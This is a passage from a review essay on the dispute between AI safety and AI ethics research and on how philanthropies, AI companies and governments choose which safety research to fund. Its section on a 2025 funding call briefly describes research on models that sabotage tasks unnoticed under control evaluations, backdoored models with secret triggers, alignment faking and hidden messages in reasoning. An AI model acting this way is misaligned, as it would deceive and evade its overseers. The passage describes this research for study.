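Some researchers want to start with the harms AI already causes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists documented harms to Black communities in health, hiring, speech recognition and language technology. Other critics add job losses, poor working conditions and environmental damage. These researchers think the people affected now have a stronger claim on researchers' time than the possible victims of a future machine, especially as many of them were already badly off. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term "deferred justice" for making these people wait until someone has dealt with speculative risks.

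These researchers also explain harm differently from *Concrete Problems*, which attributes it to mistakes in design or training. They ask who chose the goal, who profits and who can object, because a hiring system can work exactly as the employer intended and still repeat past discrimination. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues argue in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that the field usually pursues even technical-sounding aims such as efficiency in ways that give more power to those who already have it.

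Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to treating extinction as the most important risk, and accuses wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

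Present problems are also easier to study, because researchers can see whether a remedy works. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, compared fear of advanced AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. He asked how anyone could "productively worry about this problem now" when nobody had set foot on the planet. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote this as a typical objection. The objection is weaker now that researchers can experiment on far more capable systems.

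### The case for starting from extreme risks

People who would put extreme risks first argue from the size of the loss. Critch and Krueger point out that extinction would also end every benefit AI might bring, including help for the poor. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

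Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that researchers can't wait for the danger to become obvious. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The designers of the internet didn't plan for security, and engineers have been patching it for decades. People couldn't learn from an extinction the way aviation regulators learn from crashes, because there would be no survivors.

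Extreme risks may get too little attention by default. Markets may neglect them, and Critch and Krueger quote a warning that politicians may not plan far beyond their time in office. By contrast, living victims of discrimination and job losses can sue, strike or vote, though many have little power to do so.

Critch and Krueger also cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted it to give less. This supports doing more such research, but it doesn't favour either side of this disagreement, because "risks" could mean extinction or discrimination.

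Tractability is the weakest point in this case, as it was in the insurance argument of 2015. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a safety method might work on present systems, fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. Critics of research on present harms also question its tractability, arguing that an engineer can't easily turn a demand for "justice" into a change to a model.

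### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People often call these two positions "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels combine four different things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. They noticed that one career guide defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Four possible research topics show how the dimensions come apart:

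| Topic | AI involved | Time of effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now | High | Many job applicants |
| How today's apps change attitudes to privacy | Today's | Over decades | Low | Possibly whole societies |
| Automation of most office work | More advanced | Within 5–10 years | Medium | Many millions of workers |
| Losing control of superintelligent AI | Far more advanced | Possibly permanent | Low | Everyone |

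The label "near-term" suits the hiring topic and "long-term" suits superintelligence, but neither fits privacy or office work. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the binary may have led researchers to neglect such topics. They have some stake in this conclusion, since both describe their own research as mostly about the medium- and long-term effects of AI not much more advanced than today's, but their point about the labels is correct.

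The labels can also make people argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom mainly disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk now.

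The dispute is partly moral and partly factual. A person who believes in helping the worst-off first has a reason to work on inequality no matter how likely extinction is. The factual questions include how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can influence what happens. Evidence could in principle settle these, but people who agreed on all of them might still fund different research.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that the two kinds of harm are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that an existential catastrophe could also come from smaller ethical and social harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord treats it as "a single decisive event". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms could make other existential risks worse. If this is right, research on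 concentrated power could satisfy both sides. But the proposed mechanisms are still hypothetical, and they would give someone worried about discrimination little reason to fund research on machines that resist being switched off.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions. In one version of the claim, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have made people more worried about extinction, and that more investment doesn't necessarily make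 anyone ignore current harms. It does accept that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

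Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give lower ratings to immediate harms than the control group did. The results were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
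| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would have passed the usual 5% test by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants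 still thought immediate harms more likely.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make readers care less about bias or job losses, but they don't test the effects of years of coverage or how institutions behave. Funders have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, so they have to choose between problems even if readers can worry about several at once. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

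Showing that worry about extinction diverts funding from research on discrimination requires knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to AI safety because of that worry might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, in which case research on discrimination lost no funding.

### What the papers are about

Birhane and colleagues studied what mainstream machine learning researchers say they value, using the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and marked every value that a sentence presented as desirable. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on individual values 87% of the time, although agreement was only moderate after adjusting for chance.

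Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The researchers mentioned no social need in 68% of the papers and rigorously connected their work to one in only 4%. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

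The study sampled general machine learning papers, so it doesn't measure the balance between safety and ethics. It does support a complaint from both sides that computer scientists rarely discuss the harm their work could do; Critch and Krueger made this objection when writing about extinction. The percentages reflect what researchers wrote in short papers meant to impress reviewers, which may differ from what they cared about. Birhane and colleagues also concluded that the field's values concentrate power, but the percentages alone don't establish this, and it depends on how they interpreted the text.

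In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked specifically at safety papers to test the common impression that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risks each addressed.

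The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some training data is mislabeled. The next largest groups were lack of monitoring, badly specified requirements, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on machines that resist correction and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

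So most peer-reviewed safety research up to 2023 was ordinary engineering. The search terms probably exaggerate this, because "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place. However, *Whose Safety?*, a later and larger count, found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) addressed catastrophic risk.

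Present harms don't necessarily get the attention instead. *Whose Safety?* found that none of the same 2,182 papers named Black communities and that 37% described no harm at all. A classifier that tolerates bad labels, for example, may be useful without addressing either discrimination or extinction.

Counts like these also don't measure researchers' motives. Critch and Krueger observe that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to cite the smaller problems when explaining their work, to be concrete. *Concrete Problems* did this, so a reader who sorted papers by the harms they named could classify it as work on office robots. Many researchers could therefore be worried about catastrophic risk even though few papers name it. A funder also can't tell from the count whether 1.3% is too little or too much.

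### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers publish together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it contained only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it contained both, as 9.5% did. They labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were between people in the same camp.

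This figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller describe these people as focusing exclusively on safety or ethics, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have co-written a paper, because it would have made at least one of them mixed. The calculation must therefore have counted some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors.

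The method is also partly circular, since an author's label depends on the papers they wrote. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of the papers that determine each one's label are the same, so they will often end up in the same camp for that reason alone.

Roytburg and Miller's other results suggest a smaller gap. They found that co-author chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so most of these routes would pass through a few well-connected people however one divided the network.

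The two communities seem somewhat separate, but this doesn't show that the separation is harmful. Heart surgeons and cancer researchers seldom publish together either. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work, or which community deserves more money. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the content of 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. Both groups worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

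Experts' worries don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice got only about twice that. The question covered only the years up to 2030, which leaves out much of what people concerned about extinction worry about.

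## How private funders and AI companies choose research (2017–2026)

Funders have to choose research before experts agree on which problems come first. Since 2017, private donors have mostly chosen AI safety research in one of four ways. Their staff look for promising people, several evaluators feed their opinions into an algorithm, trusted individuals decide alone how to spend small budgets, or academics answer a call for proposals and reviewers pick the winners. AI companies decide what their own safety teams study, and they increasingly fund outside researchers.

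### Staff who go looking

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving chooses broad causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. For grants meant to make a catastrophe less likely, it finds formal estimates of cost-effectiveness less helpful because the goal is so hard to measure (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff instead set intermediate goals and rank possible grants against one another.

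Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff member finds a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the staff member investigates for one to three months, asking among other things what the grantee would do with larger or smaller sums. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Senior staff then usually decide within two weeks. The bodies that hold the money make their own legal checks, but more than 99.5% of the grants senior staff approved have gone ahead. Afterwards, the staff member typically asks for an update about every six months, and by default grantees don't have to write formal reports.

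The method depends heavily on trust in individuals. In an early account of its approach, Open Philanthropy said it didn't want to worry too much about whether an idea looked strong if the person or organisation was strong enough. It did not require a track record either. Under the "50/40/10 rule" it described in March 2017, a programme officer with $10 million to spend needed Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then its two leaders, to understand and support at least $5 million of the grants. Up to $4 million could go to grants that the leaders doubted but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could spend the last $1 million at their own discretion, subject to some basic checks. Open Philanthropy reasoned that an expert who has to convince many people can only make grants that are easy to explain.

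This favours early and unusual work, which suited a field that had few experienced people and almost no results to judge them by. It works badly for researchers the staff have never heard of. Open Philanthropy warned on an older application page that it expected to fund "very few proposals" from people who contacted it uninvited. Senior colleagues can object to a grant, but outsiders often lack the information to do so, because in 2017 the funder stopped publishing detailed reasons for every grant. Mistakes may also last because, as Coefficient Giving itself points out, an unprofitable company eventually runs out of money, while a philanthropy that backs the wrong projects faces no similar check.

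### The 2025 list of 21 areas

An open call can help a funder reach researchers it doesn't already know. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Applicants had until 15 April 2025 to send a 300-word summary. The announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

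Open Philanthropy's staff and technical advisers chose 21 research areas. In the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP*, a star marks the seven areas they were most eager to fund, and a dagger marks three for which they set a high bar. Open Philanthropy asked applicants with several ideas to avoid the areas marked with a dagger and ideally choose a starred one.

One starred area covers inputs that make a language model break its developer's rules. In the guide, Open Philanthropy asked for "competent" violations, in which the model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal, because it expected ordinary mistakes to become rarer as models improved. It preferred inputs that someone might type by accident over deliberate attacks. It also favoured control evaluations, which are contests that test whether safeguards would hold even if the model were hostile. A "red team" decides how the model behaves and tries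 to sabotage a useful task unnoticed, while a "blue team" tries to get the task done safely.

For a third, researchers train a model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger and see whether anyone can detect or repair the misbehavior. The guide compares this to a challenge trial, in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose to test a treatment. The guide also stars alternatives to adversarial training, the standard method, in which researchers find inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. Open Philanthropy thought this method worked poorly against new kinds of attack and made models less capable. The other starred areas are experiments on models that fake agreement with their training, hidden messages in a model's written reasoning, and practical uses of techniques that look inside a model.

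Most of these are experiments that researchers can run on existing models. The daggers marked more transparent designs for AI systems, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". The last two are the closest to the theoretical work MIRI was doing in 2014. The funder was willing to do without evidence when it knew the grantee, but it was evidently more careful with strangers, because their theories are harder to judge than their experiments.

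The guide was much more specific than the 2015 call, which was open to any project that made AI more robust or beneficial. This makes it harder for researchers to relabel their usual work to fit. Someone who writes papers on getting chatbots to answer one forbidden question can't simply submit another, because the guide requires a model that pursues a goal over several steps or in varied situations. But a precise list also relies more on the funder's judgment. If mistakes persist as models improve, a call that excludes them leaves out problems such as chatbots recommending the wrong drug dose.

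Funders' staff still do their own searches alongside open calls. Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance closed in January 2026, and according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists grants, staff would spend more time finding important gaps directly.

### Letting evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, asks several people to judge the same applications but doesn't require them to agree. Tallinn developed this "S-process" (the S stands for "simulation") with Oliver Habryka, Andrew Critch and two others. Critch also co-wrote the 2020 agenda on human extinction. Funders agree on four to twelve evaluators for each round, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

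For each applicant they assess, evaluators estimate how much good the next dollar would do, which falls as the applicant receives more. If it falls in a straight line, the estimate is:

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x ÷ m)

Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the total everyone has allocated to the applicant so far, and m is the amount beyond which more money would be useless.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $40,000 to allocate between a laboratory and a legal project. Ana values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 and thinks the laboratory could use up to $100,000, but she considers the legal project worthless. Ben values the laboratory's first dollar at 8, with a limit of $80,000, and the legal project's first dollar at 6, with a limit of $60,000. They take turns, and on each turn the algorithm sends $10,000 to whichever applicant that evaluator values more at that point.

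| Turn | Evaluator | Laboratory's next dollar | Legal project's next dollar | $10,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ben | 7 | 6 | Laboratory |
| 3 | Ana | 8 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Ben | 5 | 6 | Legal project |
| 5 | Ana | 7 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 6 | Ben | 4 | 5 | Legal project |
| 7 | Ana | 6 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 8 | Ben | 3 | 4 | Legal project |

The laboratory ends up with $50,000 and the legal project with $30,000. Ben preferred the laboratory at first, but Ana was already paying for it, so by his own estimate most of his money did more good on the legal project. If the algorithm had averaged their estimates and allocated the whole $80,000 on that basis, the legal project would have received only $10,000. Ana also can't gain influence by exaggerating. If she multiplied all her numbers by ten, she would still rank the applicants the same way and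 the allocation wouldn't change.

In a real round, the evaluators discuss the results, revise their estimates and run the simulation again (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Funders make similar estimates for the evaluators, and these determine how much money each evaluator directs. The fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, rather than those that excite every evaluator.

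The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows some extreme differences between evaluation panels. PIBBSS, a research group that draws on the study of natural and social systems, received $1,002,000 from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track and only $12,000 from the six on the Main Track. MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track, but this gap may not reflect a similar disagreement, because two of the Main Track evaluators were MIRI's president and chief executive, who may have had to recuse themselves.

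The opposite problem arises when every evaluator finds an applicant fairly good but none loves it. To help such applicants, SFF added an imaginary evaluator in 2024 whose estimates are the average of the other evaluators'. In 2025 this imaginary evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research.

A few enthusiasts can also be wrong. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly loving a harmful project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Colleagues can argue against the project or publicly disown it, but they can't veto it. SFF marks public disavowals with an asterisk beside the grantee's name. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, with two asterisks beside its name.

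The funder has the final say. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, which Tallinn had already given $1 million on his own. Tallinn also decides how far to trust each evaluator. The three people on the 2025 Fairness Track included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who had argued that AI safety was about much more than existential risk. SFF expected to recommend $2–4 million through each of the Fairness and Freedom Tracks, but the totals were $1.8 million for Fairness and $14 million for Freedom. Inviting critics to take part therefore did not give them an equal share of the money. The gap between the tracks overstates the gap in funding for fairness work, because evaluators often chose applications from outside their own track. Applicants who said they were working on fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million.

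In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) opened a version of the process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000 and one with $5 million would give up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million makes $40,000 whether or not the projects succeed. This rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which they may do by being right or persuasive. Donors can read their evaluations and watch their debates, but may not learn for years which evaluators chose well.

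### Small budgets and the collapse of FTX

In regranting, a donor gives trusted individuals a budget to spend as they see fit. SFF's version is the Speculation Grant, which pays applicants before the main round is over. Applicants usually need one to get into that round, since only those with such a grant are guaranteed consideration. If the evaluators recommend less than an applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the difference. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 this way in 2025, although the evaluators recommended only $289,000.

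Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme that rewards people for spotting projects early. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $25,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $15,000. Only bad guesses therefore reduce the grantor's budget for future grants. But the scheme measures success by the opinion of the next round's evaluators, so grantors have a reason to choose whatever those evaluators will like.

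Regranting works well for someone who needs three months' salary to test an idea, but poorly for a laboratory that needs to hire for five years. Which projects get funded depends on who the grantors know. Grantors don't need anyone else's agreement, so objections usually come after the money has been paid.

Small grants can also be hard to administer. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in grants to individuals and new projects until it announced its closure in 2026, and its managers mostly did other work in the field. Its head recalled in *Closing the LTFF* that some of the most exciting grants created the most legal risk for the charity that hosted the fund, and that this risk gradually influenced which grants seemed worth considering.

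The largest experiment with regranting ended within a year, when its funder went bankrupt. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund gave budgets to many regrantors, ran an open call, and made grants through its own staff. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Grantees who had already received money faced the risk that they might have to return it, since a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover recent payments.

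The Future Fund had spread its decisions over many people, but all of the money came from one source, so a researcher with grants from five regrantors was no safer than a researcher with one. FTX's collapse also left the field more dependent on its other large donors. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in related areas while it worked out what to do, so researchers who had never taken money from FTX had to wait as well.

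### Calls for academics

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mainly supports university research. In 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, or about $370,000 each, nearly twice the average grant in the 2015 competition. A 2025 grant of average size is enough to employ a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher for several years, so grantees are less likely to spend it on work their laboratory was already doing.

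Calls of this kind resemble ordinary science funding. The funder describes a topic, researchers submit proposals, and specialists compare them. An unknown professor has a better chance here than when a funder relies on personal contacts, and reviewers can object before any money is spent. But reviewers tend to prefer questions with a clear method and a publishable answer, and someone without a university post may not be able to apply. Payment is also slow. At Coefficient Giving in 2024, the median American university waited 50 days between approval and payment, compared with 22 days for an individual.

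### What companies promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Computing power was then one of the scarcest resources in AI research, and no philanthropist could have offered a comparable amount.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% share applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by that July, the team was promised the use of 20,000. If OpenAI's total later grew to 500,000 chips, those 20,000 would be only 4% of it. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how much computing power the team would get in each of the four years.

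The team published research on questions such as whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise or check whether it was kept, and the people who objected from inside could do little except leave.

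Companies do a great deal of safety research, and this doesn't mean they can't be trusted to do it. But a public commitment is useful only if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. For instance, OpenAI could have published how many chip-hours the team used each quarter.

Companies also publish lists of research they would like others to do. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on supervising stronger models, understanding models' inner workings and related problems. In January 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers recommended a longer list of topics, including whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Such lists help with adoption, the weakest step in getting research used, because a company is more likely to adopt a method it asked for. The lists are less likely to include research the company would find unwelcome, such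 as how to make developers liable for accidents. People who depend on the company for money or access to its models may find its list difficult to ignore.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, has far more to spend. It planned to give away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and computer security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation also supports community groups. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025 and committed a further $50 million for 2026.

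The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it has a financial reason to avoid research that would hurt the company. Even with good intentions, it may find it easier to fund defences against other people's misuse of AI than an investigation of OpenAI's own decisions. One remedy is to let somebody else choose the projects. OpenAI did this on a smaller scale when it contributed £5.6 million to the British government's £27 million Alignment Project, as UK AISI announced.

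### A few donors

A few people strongly influence what safety researchers study. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, several times as much as any other private donor, and most of it came from one couple. The newer methods involve more people in funding decisions, but much of the money still comes from a few donors. Habryka's provisional list of funders for the first round of Lightcone Commons came to about $24 million, of which Tallinn was to provide $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million.

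Even a grantee with many funders may depend on the same few people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the organisation's main supporters as Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund, and argues that having several helps it stay independent. But CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund's initial money came from four AI companies and a few philanthropists, including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. If Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt all lost interest in AI safety, all five supporters would be affected.

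The three men also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. There is no public evidence that these investments changed any grant. They may have invested for the same reason they gave to charity, to make AI development safer. Still, a researcher who wants to argue that companies like Anthropic shouldn't exist might reasonably wonder how the main donors would react.

Coefficient Giving replies that the market would not have paid for this work. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund recalls that few others were making such grants in 2017. This is a convincing defence of the early grants, because researchers were better off with a narrow group of donors, whatever their biases, if the alternative was almost no research. The argument is less convincing for the present arrangement, since more people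 are now willing to fund the work.

Some funders have quite different interests. Ten large American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pooled $500 million over five years for AI in the public interest (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*). Donor concentration is therefore mainly a problem for research on extreme risks, since people who study AI's effects on communities and democracy have other sources of funding. Coefficient Giving is also trying to attract new donors, and money from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz more than doubled in 2025, from over $100 million the year before. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of what outside donors have given on its advice went to global health.

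Tallinn has tried to attract other donors by making some of his money conditional. About $9.7 million of SFF's recommendations in 2025 were matching pledges, which grantees receive only if they raise money elsewhere, and his $10 million for Lightcone Commons depended on other funders giving the same amount. Matching gives small donors a reason to contribute, although Tallinn and his evaluators still choose which grantees are offered it.

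Researchers turned down by a large donor need another source of money, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, found one. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it $2.6 million for its discussion site LessWrong and new projects, but only a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone. A less well-known group might not have found a second donor, and nobody has published a count of what happened to the applicants Coefficient Giving turned down.

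The next large source of money may be the staff of AI companies, many of whom have become rich from their shares. *Closing the LTFF* reports significant interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. This money would make the field much less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn. More of the funding for research on the dangers of AI would also come from people who have worked for the companies building it, and whose remaining shares would lose value if the research led to strict limits on those companies.

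## Government plans and international consensus statements (2016–2026)

Governments have published plans for AI research since 2016. More recently, they have also funded safety programmes and brought scientists from rival countries together to agree on priorities. Public funding doesn't depend on an AI company's share price or the opinions of a few donors. The US government has asked for fairly similar safety research under three presidents, but its reasons have changed.

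### The American research plans

In May 2016 the White House ordered a national strategy for AI research, partly to track progress and get the most out of federal investment. A task force from NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, drew up the strategy and concentrated on areas that industry was unlikely to address. According to NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the ultimate goal was to bring "a range of positive benefits to society" while minimising negative effects. This goal, like most definitions of beneficial AI, is too broad to help anyone choose between projects.

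The plan came out in October 2016, with one strategy on ethical, legal and social questions and another on safety and security. GCRI (2022), a think tank that studies global catastrophes, quotes the plan's statement that designing ethics and value alignment into AI systems "remains an open research area". The safety strategy closely resembled the long-term half of the 2015 priorities document. It called for research on systems that rewrite themselves, including ways to confine them during testing, to check that they keep their designers' goals, and to let them infer what their users value.

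A companion White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, a passage reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The officials reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They thought it could best prepare for speculative risks by working on present problems with security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. This reasoning is sensible for work like verification, which is useful either way, but it doesn't hold for research that matters mainly if the fears are justified. The government's own research plan had just asked for research of that kind, on how to confine a system that rewrites itself.

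The first Trump administration asked the public how to revise the plan. AAAI (2018), which had over 3,000 members, called the original plan significant and commented on each strategy. The White House's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) kept the strategies on ethics and safety and added one on partnerships with companies. An executive order that year directed federal agencies to prioritise AI research in their annual budgets, which an open letter cannot do. But the order covered all AI research, so an agency could comply without spending anything on safety.

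The Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), has nine strategies and goes into most detail on ethics. The questions it raises include how to stop AI from widening inequality, for instance if only wealthy hospitals can afford it, and how organisations should choose between mathematical definitions of bias that give conflicting recommendations. It also suggests setting up boards, like those that review medical experiments, to steer researchers away from questions that risk harm without any clear benefit.

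The 2023 update's discussion of safety starts with the question of how much testing is enough before people use a system that nobody can fully explain. The update calls for tests that scale to larger models, mathematical proofs about AI software, and ways to check large systems that combine many AI and ordinary parts. It mentions the existential risk from artificial general intelligence only in a short paragraph on long-term risks, which it describes as difficult to quantify and in need of more research. The 2016 plan was more specific about what to study.

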